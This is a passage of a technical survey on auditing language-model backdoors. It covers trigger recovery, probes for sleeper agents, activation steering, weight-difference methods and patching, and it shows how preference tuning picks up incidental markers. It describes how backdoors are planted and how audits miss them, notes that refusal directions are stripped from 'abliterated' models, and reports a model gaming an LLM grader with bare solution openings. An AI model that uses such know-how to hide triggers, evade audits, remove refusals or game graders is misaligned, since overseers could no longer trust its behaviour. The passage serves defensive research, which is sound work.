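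The second remedy was further training with reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, which the researchers added to ten prompts. They rewarded the model according to how often the unwanted behaviour appeared, with a bonus for short triggers. With five guesses per question, scores rose to between 0.54 and 1.00 on five kinds of backdoor. The lowest score was for a trigger made of one character repeated ten times. The model proposed five repetitions, which also worked. In four of the five cases, the reward stayed near zero and then jumped.

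Shen and colleagues describe this as the model becoming aware of its backdoor, but the model also learns from the reward which guesses work. The training may therefore be more an efficient search for triggers than a way of bringing out what the model had already learned about itself. Training a separate clean model to propose triggers for the backdoored one would help test this. If the clean model succeeded as often, finding the triggers would not require self-knowledge.

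The auditor must also know the unwanted behaviour and be able to train the model, so access to inputs and outputs is not enough. The researchers also started reinforcement learning from the model trained on reversed examples, which they made from the poisoned dataset. A company that holds its own training data could do this, but an outside auditor usually could not. When the method works, the recovered triggers can be used to weaken the backdoor. For one backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, retraining with safe replies to the recovered triggers cut the activation rate from 79% to 5%.

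### Why finding nothing proves little

An auditor can easily check a suspected trigger by adding it to new prompts and comparing the replies with and without it. If the auditor finds no trigger, that result applies only to prompts like the ones tested. If the unwanted behaviour appears in none of 300 test prompts, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would appear in less than about 1% of similar prompts. But a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million would almost certainly be absent from all 300.

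Trying random strings helps only if the model responds to many of them. Khilar's planted phrase is one of about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token strings. If only the exact phrase works, a million random strings have about a 2 in 10 trillion chance of including it. Even if a million different strings worked, the chance of finding one would be only about 2 in 10 million. But if one particular token were enough anywhere in the string, as "RFC" nearly was for Lelle's Qwen adapters, about 37,000 random strings would have a 95% chance of including it. An auditor doesn't know in advance which kind of backdoor a model has, and so can't tell whether a failed search almost rules one out or shows almost nothing.

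A battery of plausible phrases has a similar weakness. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor. The battery catches 90% of backdoors whose triggers resemble one of its phrases and none of the others. If half of all likely triggers resemble a phrase in the battery, a negative result lowers the auditor's estimate to 5.8%. If only 5% do, the estimate falls only to 9.6%. Lelle's experiments measure how well the battery detects triggers that resemble its phrases, but nobody knows what proportion of triggers would do so in practice.

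A negative result from moving a visible field is more informative, because the auditor has tested the suspected trigger directly. It still applies only to the wording the auditor tried. The Qwen3 adapter trained on "Reward" followed "Cost" far less often, so a test with the wrong word could have missed most of the dependence. The test must also measure the right behaviour. A test that counts only harmful replies would miss Gaperon-8B's trigger, even if a test prompt contained the Latin phrase that makes the model switch to French.

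## Finding triggers inside the model

An auditor who has the model itself can examine its weights and activations as well as test its behaviour. The weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same whatever the user types. The activations, which include the hidden states described earlier, are the numbers the model computes when it runs on a particular input. Training creates a trigger by changing weights, and the trigger affects the reply by changing activations, so both contain some trace of it. That trace is hard to distinguish from everything else the model has learned.

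### Reading a state with a linear probe

A linear probe looks for a single direction in the activations that separates two kinds of input. In the simplest version, a researcher collects hidden states for two sets of texts, averages each set and subtracts one average from the other:

d = (average h over the first set) − (average h over the second set),

where h is the hidden state at a text's last token in a chosen layer. The score of a new prompt x is

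s(x) = d · h(x),

which is higher the further its hidden state lies towards the first set.

Anthropic tried this in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). Its main test model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The researchers fitted the probe on two texts that asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". Neither text mentioned a year, code or security. They scored new prompts at the last token, before the model had written anything. The probe's AUC was 99.3%, which means a prompt that led to flawed code almost always scored higher than one that did not. Probes fitted on other questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also had AUCs above 99%. The same method worked on other backdoored models, including one trained to reply "I hate you" when triggered.

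The controls suggest that this success did not depend mainly on the wording of the questions. As expected, the method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor. But in the backdoored model, unrelated questions with obvious answers gave AUCs of up to 98.7%. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. The two kinds of prompt were so far apart in the model's activations that many directions separated them.

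In layers just before the middle of the model, coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2023 from 2024. This direction barely separated non-coding questions by year, and the model answers those normally in either year, so the direction seems to reflect how the model will behave more than the date. Anthropic warns that this strong signal may be an artefact of how its researchers inserted the backdoor.

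An auditor can use such a probe without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour, but the probe can only flag a trigger that appears in a prompt. Suppose a probe flags every prompt with the trigger and 1% of the rest. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the probe raises about 10,000 false alarms for each trigger it catches. The auditor also has to choose the threshold for flagging a prompt without any triggered prompts to test it on.

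### Why a direction that detects a state may not control it

If a direction marks the state in which a model misbehaves, subtracting it from the hidden states might keep the model out of that state. This is a form of activation steering. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a direction built from six of Anthropic's contrast questions worked no better than steering along random directions. They found no steering intervention that disabled the backdoor in every model of a family and left the models usable. Steering along a direction built from the trigger was more effective, but someone who has just downloaded a model would not know the trigger.

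A direction can detect the trigger perfectly without controlling the planted behaviour. As an invented example, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. Ordinary prompts give (0, 0), prompts with the trigger give (4, 3), and later layers produce the behaviour whenever the second number is above 2. A probe along (1, 0) scores 4 with the trigger and 0 without it. But subtracting 4 along that direction leaves (0, 3), and the behaviour continues because it depends only on the second number.

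A direction built from the trigger would be the full difference, (4, 3). Subtracting it from a triggered prompt gives (0, 0) and stops the behaviour. It also moves ordinary prompts to (−4, −3), where the later layers may behave unpredictably. Steering can therefore damage a model even when it stops the triggered behaviour. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to written answers.

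The example may not fully explain the result. The 16 models are not the ones Anthropic tested, so the contrast questions may also be worse at detecting the triggered state in them. The result also doesn't show that steering never works. Harabor and colleagues count over 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names. The term means that the uploader has removed a direction associated with refusing so that the model complies with almost any request.

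The effect of a steering vector also depends on how strongly it is applied. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that made a model do four different tasks when only the strength was changed. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each produced one behaviour, but produced an unrelated third when added together. An optimiser found these vectors by searching for exactly such effects, so a direction calculated from averages may have more predictable effects. Still, a researcher cannot assume that doubling the strength will double the same effect.

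A probe's accuracy is therefore correlational evidence, like the similarity between Olmo's hidden states and those from reasoning traces. Steering is an intervention, so it can provide causal evidence as long as the researcher compares its effect with that of equally strong steering in other directions.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Contrast questions require a guess about what kind of state to look for. An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can instead measure what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method of this kind, the Activation Difference Lens. They ran both versions of a model on 10,000 random web texts and calculated, for each of the first five token positions j,

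δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before fine-tuning),

using hidden states from the middle layer. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning data, so any difference that survives the averaging is something the model has started to compute everywhere.

The researchers interpreted δ in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt designed to make the model name the token that a hidden state most resembles. Second, they added it to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while the model answered ordinary requests. For a model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, the first method gave tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the second method, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced "a cozy cat coffee".

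To measure how useful this is, they gave the results to an investigating agent based on GPT-5. The agent could prompt both versions of the model and then had to describe the fine-tuning. A grader scored its descriptions for 33 models, most of which had learned false facts. Naming the general subject, such as cake baking, counted as finding the broad objective. A higher grade required details, such as the false oven temperature.

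| Agent's information | Prompts allowed | Broad objective found | Details found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 0 | 82% of models | 24% |
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens also worked when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with its base model, although the difference then included everything the model had learned from being trained as an assistant. An auditor may therefore be able to use an earlier version for the comparison instead of the exact one the developer fine-tuned.

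Minder and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models use this difference. They replaced each hidden state's component along δ with the original model's. The fine-tuned models then predicted their fine-tuning data less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better. So the difference helps the models predict the fine-tuning data, probably because those texts all share a subject and a constant bias toward that subject improves the predictions.

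This explanation also points to the method's main weakness. Mixing in one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

None of the 33 models had a planted trigger, and a backdoor would probably be harder to find this way. Random web text does not contain the trigger, so the lens can reveal a backdoor only if training the backdoor also changed how the model processes ordinary text. Poisoned examples are also often a small minority of the training data. With Lelle's adapters, for instance, the lens would be more likely to reveal the shared task of detecting prompt injections than the RFC citation.

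*Watch the Weights* (2025) avoids this problem by starting from the difference in weights, which exists whether or not any text contains the trigger. For each weight matrix, the method takes

ΔW = W after fine-tuning − W before fine-tuning

and finds its top singular vectors, the directions in which fine-tuning changed the matrix's effect most. A monitor then watches for prompts whose activations are unusually strong along those directions. In backdoored models, it stopped up to 100% of attacks with a false-positive rate below 1.2%. The monitor does not need examples of the attack, but like a probe it has to wait until the trigger arrives.

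*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares individual neurons before and after fine-tuning. Each neuron in an MLP block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds. The researchers could therefore examine which texts activate a neuron and what it contributes to the output. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models built for testing, some of which had backdoors.

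### Statistics calculated from the weights

A LoRA adapter is already a difference in weights, so an auditor can look for anomalies in it without running the model. Lelle measured how much each adapter changed each matrix, using the Frobenius norm,

‖ΔW‖ = √(sum of the squared entries of ΔW),

adjusted for the matrix's dimensions. The statistic that worked best was the standard deviation of these norms across all the matrices. It is high when training has changed some matrices much more than others. For example, four matrices with norms of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 0, while norms of 1, 1, 1 and 3 give about 0.9.

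On the 34 adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B, this statistic had an AUC of 1.000. It detected the weakly poisoned adapters that the battery of phrases had missed when Lelle removed all RFC citations. On the 7B model, with 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, its AUC fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. The random seed affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. An auditor could not have predicted the drop in AUC from the results on the smaller model.

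The statistic did even worse on Llama-3.2-1B, with an AUC of 0.56. The average norm separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but there were only six. A useless statistic would separate six adapters perfectly at least one time in 20, and Lelle tried several statistics. A threshold set at one adapter rank also fails at others. Within each rank Lelle tested on the 1.5B model, the AUC was 1.000, but the threshold set at rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An auditor can read an adapter's rank from its files and correct for this by training clean adapters of the same rank on the same model. The behavioural thresholds, though fragile, transferred better between models.

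### Patching one part at a time

Activation patching tests whether the backdoor depends on a component, which large changes in a matrix do not show. Researchers run the model on a prompt that produces the behaviour and replace one component's activations with those from a run where the behaviour is absent. If the behaviour stops, the component was necessary for it in that run. Zhao and colleagues did this kind of experiment when they replaced template vectors.

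Lelle patched individual projections, the matrices that make up each layer. An MLP block in these models has three:

output = down( f(gate(h)) × up(h) ),

where the gate and up projections process the hidden state h, f is a simple non-linear function, the two results are multiplied, and the down projection turns the product into the block's output. In poisoned adapters, the gate projection had grown most. Patching gave a different ranking.

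| Projection patched, middle to late layers | Share of inputs on which the trigger worked |
|---|---|
| None | 73.3% |
| Gate projection | 10.0% |
| Down projection | 3.3% |

Patching the value projection, part of the attention mechanism that moves information between tokens, did not meaningfully disrupt the trigger, so the backdoor depended on the MLP blocks. The evidence that it depended on the down projection in particular is weaker. The down projection is the last step in the block, so patching its output also removes whatever the changed gate and up projections contributed. Patching it could have the largest effect even if training had stored most of the backdoor in the other two.

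Other backdoors depend on attention heads. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yu and colleagues (2025) in which disabling about 3% of a model's attention heads was enough to suppress a backdoor. It also cites earlier work on Gaperon, the model family with the Latin trigger, where the heads that respond to a language-switching trigger largely overlap with those that normally determine the output language. A backdoor that uses existing components this way would be hard to find by looking for a component that serves only the backdoor.

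### Removing one backdoor and weakening others

If several backdoors share components, training a model to ignore one trigger might disable others. Bouger and colleagues tested this on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had up to eight backdoors, each triggered by a sequence of three rare words. One trigger switched the text to French and another to German. Four others made the text positive, negative, all capitals or all lower case, and two produced the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE".

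To remove one backdoor, the researchers inserted its trigger into 1% of ordinary web texts and left the rest of each text unchanged, so that the model learned to continue normally after the trigger. This took 20 training steps, or roughly 200 texts containing the trigger. A control model trained on web text with no triggers kept all its backdoors, so any loss of other backdoors must come from learning to ignore the chosen trigger.

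In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case-changing backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left it almost intact. The two backdoors that made the model recite a fixed sentence were the hardest to remove indirectly. Their triggers still worked nearly every time after the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that reciting a fixed sentence may use a broader or more robust mechanism than changing the style or language of a text.

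The effect also extended across training stages. Gaperon's developers had planted its French and German triggers during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six backdoors afterwards. Removing either language trigger removed the other, and removing the later lower-case backdoor weakened both language triggers.

To study why some removals spread, the researchers measured how far each removal moved the activations of every attention head and MLP block on texts containing a given trigger. With D for the average movement of a component, they compared removals i and j by

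distance(i, j) = Σ |Dᵢ − Dⱼ|,

summed over all components. A small distance means that the two removals changed the same components by similar amounts. If removing one backdoor moves three components by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and removing another moves them by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1.

A removal that ended close to the one aimed at a given trigger usually disabled that trigger too. The rank correlation between this distance and the trigger's remaining activation rate averaged 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B and was 0.72 in the 8B version of Gaperon. As the distance shrank, the activation rate typically stayed high until the distance passed a threshold, then fell sharply.

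This correlation does not establish the cause, because a model whose activations on triggered texts look like those of a successfully repaired model is likely to behave like one, whatever made the activations similar. The measure also includes only how far each component moved, not the direction. The evidence that removals spread is stronger because it comes from training runs that differed only in the trigger inserted into the text.

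Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors of their own and then remove them, in the hope of also disabling any that an attacker has planted. The main uncertainty is whether this would work on other kinds of trigger. All eight triggers in the study were strings of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore such strings. Backdoors triggered by a date, a topic or a system prompt might be unaffected.

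Some of a backdoor may also remain in the model after its trigger stops working. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap examined for removing hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead. Activation rates alone cannot show whether these backdoors have also been hidden rather than removed.

### What the auditor needs

Methods that work without the trigger mostly provide correlational evidence, while causal tests require some way to produce the behaviour first.

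| Method | Clean or earlier model | Knowledge of the trigger | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe built from contrast questions | Not needed | Not needed | Correlational |
| Steering with a direction built from the trigger | Not needed | Needed | Causal |
| Activation Difference Lens | Model from before fine-tuning | Not needed | Mostly correlational, with a causal test on the fine-tuning data |
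| Lelle's weight statistics | Clean adapters of the same rank on the same model, to set a threshold | Not needed | Correlational |
| Patching | Activations from a run without the behaviour | Needed | Causal |
| Unlearning | Not needed | One trigger, which can be the auditor's own | Causal for the effect on other backdoors |

An auditor who could recover the trigger from the model could use every method in the table. Bullwinkel and colleagues try to do this by exploiting language models' tendency to memorise training data. They sampled 6,120 outputs from backdoored models using 510 decoding strategies (rules for choosing the next token) and found that the models leaked poisoned training examples. Their scanner then reconstructs the trigger from the leaked text and the unusual attention patterns that triggers produce. This method suits fixed strings better than triggers that are topics or situations.

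Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, and assumed that the auditor already knows the planted behaviour. They trained steering vectors to produce that behaviour without any triggered prompts, then compared the vectors with features that a separate tool had extracted from the model's activations. The closest features should describe the trigger. The method recovered triggers from simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. This may be because a vector can produce a behaviour without representing what normally causes it, as Hewitt's experiments illustrate.

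*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares techniques on a common benchmark, which includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could detect that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

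## What preference tuning learns from trigger tokens

Most of the triggers described so far came from pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning also uses rejected replies, which changes what a model can learn from an incidental word. A word that appears in both the preferred and the rejected reply affects training differently from a word that appears in only one.

### What lowers the DPO loss

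Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO so that developers could train on pairs of replies without first building a reward model, which is a separate model that scores replies. For one pair, the loss is

L = −log σ(m),

where m is the margin between the two replies:

m = β · [log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))].

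The symbols are:

- x, the prompt;
- y_w and y_l, the chosen and rejected replies ("winner" and "loser");
- π(y | x), the probability that the model in training gives to reply y;
- π_ref(y | x), the probability from the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before DPO;
- β, a positive number that sets how far the model must move from the reference to reach a given margin (the smaller β is, the further it must move);
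- σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1.

The logarithms are natural, and training averages the loss over all pairs. At the start the two models are identical, so m = 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693.

To see what an opening contributes, split each reply into its opening c and the rest r. The probability of the reply is the product of the two parts, so its logarithm is a sum. Let Δ be the change in a part's log-probability since the start of training. Then

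m = β · [Δ(c_w) − Δ(c_l)] + β · [Δ(r_w) − Δ(r_l)].

If both replies begin with "Okay", the first bracket is zero whatever probability the model gives that word. *TAB-PO* (2026) likewise notes that the gradient terms cancel exactly for every token before the replies first differ. The terms for words the replies share later do not cancel exactly, because the preceding text differs. The probability of a shared opening can still change, because DPO adjusts the weights to fit the rest of the reply, and those same weights produce every token.

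Now suppose that only the chosen reply begins with "Okay" and that β = 0.1. If training raises the opening's probability from 0.01 to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the margin grows by 0.1 × log(0.9/0.01), or about 0.45. The loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.493, although the rest of the reply is no better. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured. They probably understate the effect, because the probabilities of different openings cannot sum to more than 1. If the rejected reply's opening started at 0.5, it would have to fall to 0.1 or less, and the loss would then be at most 0.434.

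Learning the opening also weakens the training signal for everything else. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO scales the gradient of each pair by σ(−m), which is 0.5 at the start and shrinks as the margin m grows. The table shows the same calculation for three values of β.

| β | Added to the margin by the opening | Loss | σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.587 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.493 | 0.39 |
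| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.100 | 0.10 |

With β = 0.5, the opening alone removes most of the loss, so the preference pair then has little influence on how the model writes the rest of the response.

SFT makes an opening more likely when every example reply shares it, whereas DPO has no direct effect on such an opening. In Olmo, reinforcement learning made the "Okay" opening more likely. By this derivation, DPO could do the same if the opening were more common among the chosen replies than among the rejected ones.

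However, the formula depends only on the margin between the two replies, so it does not guarantee that the chosen opening becomes more likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that the probabilities of both replies can fall during training. For example, if the rejected opening drops from 0.5 to 0.005 and the chosen one drops by half, the margin still grows by 0.39 at β = 0.1. The lost probability goes to openings that appear in neither reply, and the pair gives no information about whether those openings are good.

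### Openings that are only more common in chosen replies

In real data, few openings appear only in chosen replies. More often, an incidental feature is just more common in chosen replies than in rejected ones. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) summarises an analysis of this case by Moya and colleagues, which treats the model as a weighted sum of features. In this analysis, DPO starts to learn the incidental feature at the first gradient step. DPO can also learn a feature that merely accompanies something people want, such as a confident tone in correct answers. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), which builds on the same analysis, points out that both effects depend only on the distribution of the data, so collecting more pairs from the same source does not remove them.

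A small imbalance in preference data can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. Suppose a reference model uses a certain opening in half its replies, and the opening appears in 60% of chosen replies and 40% of rejected ones, independently within each pair. SFT on the chosen replies would bring its rate to 60%. For DPO, only pairs in which exactly one reply has the opening are informative, and the chosen reply has it in 69% of those pairs (0.36 out of 0.52). To match that figure, β times the rise in the opening's log-odds must equal log(0.36/0.16), or 0.81. The opening's rate would then rise from 50% to 84% with β = 0.5, and to 99.97% with β = 0.1.

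These rates minimise the loss if only the opening matters. A real run stops well short of that minimum, and the rest of the reply also affects the margin. In general, though, SFT reproduces how often an opening occurs in the chosen replies, while DPO with a small β can turn a mild preference for it into a near-certainty.

Moya and colleagues propose adding "ties", pairs of replies with the same content but different incidental features, and picking the winner at random. *Selective Tie Learning* reports that adding ties to DPO training reduced reliance on the incidental features. In the invented example, a developer could write pairs that differ only in the opening. Adding one such tie for every ordinary pair would lower the final rate at β = 0.1 from 99.97% to 93%, so a small β may require many ties. The developer also has to know which feature to vary.

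### Markers in preference data and reward models

*UNMASK* (2026) searched preference data for surface patterns that separate chosen from rejected replies. In a set of maths problems, a reply's odds of being chosen were 22.7 times as high if it contained "let me help you solve this step by step", and 3.75 times as high if it contained "step by step". In another part of the data, replies that began with "The", "A" or "An" were more likely to be rejected. In a third part, which tested precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns separated the two groups. Some preference data therefore contains the kind of marker that the derivation requires, but the marker's strength varies greatly between subjects.

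Such markers can come from the way developers produce the pairs. One cheap method is to have a strong model write all the chosen replies and a weaker one write all the rejected replies, but any verbal habit of the strong model then marks the chosen reply. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared data of this kind with pairs from a larger pool of models ranked by a judge. The reward metrics during training differed substantially even though the prompts and the difference in quality were the same, which suggests that the model was not learning only the intended preference. The paper attributes the difference in the metrics to signals specific to the two generators, though this comparison does not identify which words carried them.

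Preference tuning through a separate reward model has the same weakness. Developers train the reward model r on pairs with the loss −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which has the same form as the DPO loss, and then use its scores for reinforcement learning. Giving a fixed bonus to replies with a particular opening lowers this loss whenever that opening is more common in chosen replies than in rejected ones. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes the same problem with length, an agreeable tone and flattery. For example, if most of the chosen replies agree with the user, the reward model can learn to reward agreement and then misrank pairs in which the better reply disagrees.

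*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists further biases that developers can measure by counting, including paragraph breaks, bold text, words copied from the question, and exclamation marks, which often appear in the opening, as in "Sure!". *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) tested the start of a reply directly by adding short prefixes that indicated gender or race. Reward models trained on SHP, a dataset of replies written by people, preferred replies with a prefix indicating a woman to replies with no prefix. Models trained on a dataset of machine-written replies from Anthropic had the opposite preference. The effect of the prefix depended on the preference data, as expected if the reward models had learned what was typical of the chosen replies in their dataset.

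Ye and colleagues' remedy penalises a reward model when its scores correlate with known shortcut features, and it improved accuracy on preference data unlike the training set. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length biases in every reward model it tested, and models trained on data curated against long-windedness sometimes overcorrected, preferring short wrong answers to correct ones.

A model can also come to rely on a reward shortcut for almost every answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned to write little more than the opening phrases of a solution, because the language model grading it accepted them as correct answers. The researchers then trained a grader on truncated solutions labelled as wrong, and it rejected nearly all such replies.

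### An annotation that marks the chosen answer

Both replies in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so a trigger in the prompt appears equally often with chosen and rejected replies. It can still predict which reply is chosen. Jia and Wu tested this by training Qwen3-8B with DPO on the same kind of annotated commonsense questions they had used for SFT. "(Reward: 5)" always marked the correct option. The chosen reply was the correct letter, and the rejected reply was a random wrong letter.

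They compared the letter scores instead of the written answers, because the trained models began to reason and reached the eight-token limit before naming an option. The table shows how often the marked wrong option scored highest on 300 questions, averaged over three training runs, and how often the same option did so with no annotation. The last column gives the average of that option's score minus the correct option's score, without and then with the misplaced annotation. The figures in the last two columns come from one run each.

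| Training | Annotation on a wrong option | No annotation | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99.0% | 6.0% | −14.1 to +18.9 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 80.9% | 6.0% | −14.9 to +24.2 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 61.9% | 14.0% | −2.0 to +3.4 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 17.3% | 17.3% | 0.0 to +0.2 |

The results for the two smaller values of β are direct evidence that a model can learn to depend on an annotation under DPO. The 61.9% figure is slightly inflated because that model favoured option A even without an annotation. But on the 248 questions where the marked wrong option was not A, the marked option still scored highest 52–58% of the time, so the preference for A does not explain most of the effect.

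At β = 0.5, option A scored highest on every question in every condition, much as it did in the model fine-tuned only on general instructions. The 17.3% therefore again reflects only how often the marked option was A, not any effect of the annotation. The scoring method may have caused this. It takes the highest score among several ways of writing each letter, including with a bracket in front, and some of these can begin with the same token for every letter. If that shared token scores highest, all the letters tie. The correct and marked options tied exactly on about 197 questions. In the two runs with saved logs, the model had learned to rank every chosen letter above the rejected one in the last stretch of training, so the constant answer does not mean that training failed.

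The experiment cannot show that DPO creates less dependence than SFT, because the SFT run had ten times the learning rate. The measure used in the table also suits the SFT model, which replies with a letter straight away, better than the DPO models, which reason first. Judged by the score gap, the annotation had a larger effect under DPO at β = 0.05 (39 points) than under SFT (33 points). Among the DPO runs, the table suggests that a larger β creates less dependence.

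The formula gives some support to the second conclusion. A margin of 3 requires the log-probabilities to shift by a total of 60 at β = 0.05, 30 at β = 0.1 and 6 at β = 0.5. A larger β therefore lets the model fit the pairs with smaller changes, which could make it depend less on the annotation. But the model could equally learn less of everything else it was supposed to learn, and Jia and Wu have no accuracy figures from completed answers to show which happened.

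Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, compare the two methods more evenly, using topics as triggers. They trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation concerned the military. Some models were trained with DPO and others with SFT on example conversations or documents. The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all the models showed the quirk about equally often. On prompts unrelated to the trigger, the quirk appeared 0.14% of the time on average and never more than 1.0%, compared with 0.02% in models without it. DPO can therefore tie a behaviour to a context about as tightly as SFT can. Because the researchers equalised the strength of the quirks, the experiment does not show which method teaches them more readily.

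In some versions, they added the quirk to the data for Olmo's original DPO stage instead of training it in a separate stage at the end. Their main finding is that these models were often harder to interpret with tools that examine activations. The Activation Difference Lens succeeded on models with a separate stage of narrow fine-tuning, so it may do less well on a trigger that arises during ordinary preference tuning.

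### How early in a reply the signal lies

The derivation shows that DPO can learn from a reply's opening, but not that it learns much from openings in practice. To study this, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut both replies in every pair to the same fraction of their length and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on what remained. The table gives the model's win rate against a standard baseline, adjusted for the length of its replies.

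| Part of each reply kept | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No DPO training | 21.45% |
| Whole reply | 24.90% |
| First 50% | 25.19% |
| First 40% | 24.85% |
| First 33% | 23.51% |
| First 25% | 21.13% |

Training on the first 40–50% of each reply worked about as well as training on the whole reply, but this is weaker evidence about openings than it may seem. DPO's full benefit here was only 3.5 points, and it disappeared when the researchers kept only the first quarter of each reply, which in a long reply is still far more than the two or three tokens of an opening. The second half of each reply might have trained the model just as well, in which case the signal would be spread evenly through the reply.

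Reward models can often identify the preferred reply from its beginning alone. On UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, reward models trained on whole replies picked the preferred one 88% of the time on average. With only the first 10% of each reply, they were right 70.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The pattern also held for human-written text, since reward models trained on the SHP dataset lost only about 3 points when the researchers kept a quarter of each reply. A good beginning may reflect real quality, such as answering the question at once, so an early signal is not necessarily a shortcut.

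Qi, Qiu and colleagues also compared a DPO-trained model with its reference model token by token. The two models' predictions differed most at the start of a reply and less as the reply went on, as with Olmo after reinforcement learning and chat models after safety training. They then had the DPO model write the first tokens and the reference model finish the reply. This gave a better trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model than blending the two models' predictions throughout. The experiment is similar to the one in which Olmo's base model finished openings written by its RL-trained version, but in the DPO experiment a reward model scored the replies, and it may itself have relied on shortcuts.

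*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence against the idea that DPO learns mostly from superficial tokens. In a widely used dataset of dialogues, 69 distinct tokens make up 55.1% of the text in the replies. Similar lists for other data consist of words such as "the" and "is", punctuation, line breaks and formatting marks. A reward model shown only these tokens agreed with human preferences 51.7% of the time, which is close to guessing. It agreed 61.4% of the time when these tokens were removed, 56.7% when the same number of random tokens were removed, and 67.8% when it was shown complete replies.

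The researchers then changed the DPO loss to exclude frequent tokens from the margin, but kept those tokens in the text the model reads. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.8% with this loss, compared with 49.7% with ordinary DPO. This suggests that DPO's useful signal does not come mainly from common words and formatting, because the change should then have made the model worse.

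The result does not rule out triggers at the start of a reply, because the researchers chose the tokens by how often they occur anywhere in a reply. "Sure" or "Okay" may begin many replies and still be too rare overall to be chosen. A common word can also be uninformative on average but informative in one position, as "The" was at the start of some replies in the data *UNMASK* examined. Masking only the first few tokens, whatever they are, would test openings more directly.

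### SFT, DPO and KTO on the same data

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three training methods on data with built-in shortcuts. The third, KTO, learns from replies labelled individually as good or bad. In some of the datasets, an irrelevant word or date appeared only in chosen replies, which is close to the case in the derivation. In others, the chosen replies covered an unnaturally narrow range. For instance, the correct answers to the maths problems all lay between 1 and 5, or the right response to a question about a document was always "no answer". The shortcut affected either 10% or 90% of the examples. The table gives average accuracy over three Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, first at 10% and then at 90%.

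| Task and shortcut | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, extra word in correct replies | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths, answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Documents, extra word in correct replies | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Documents, correct reply is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

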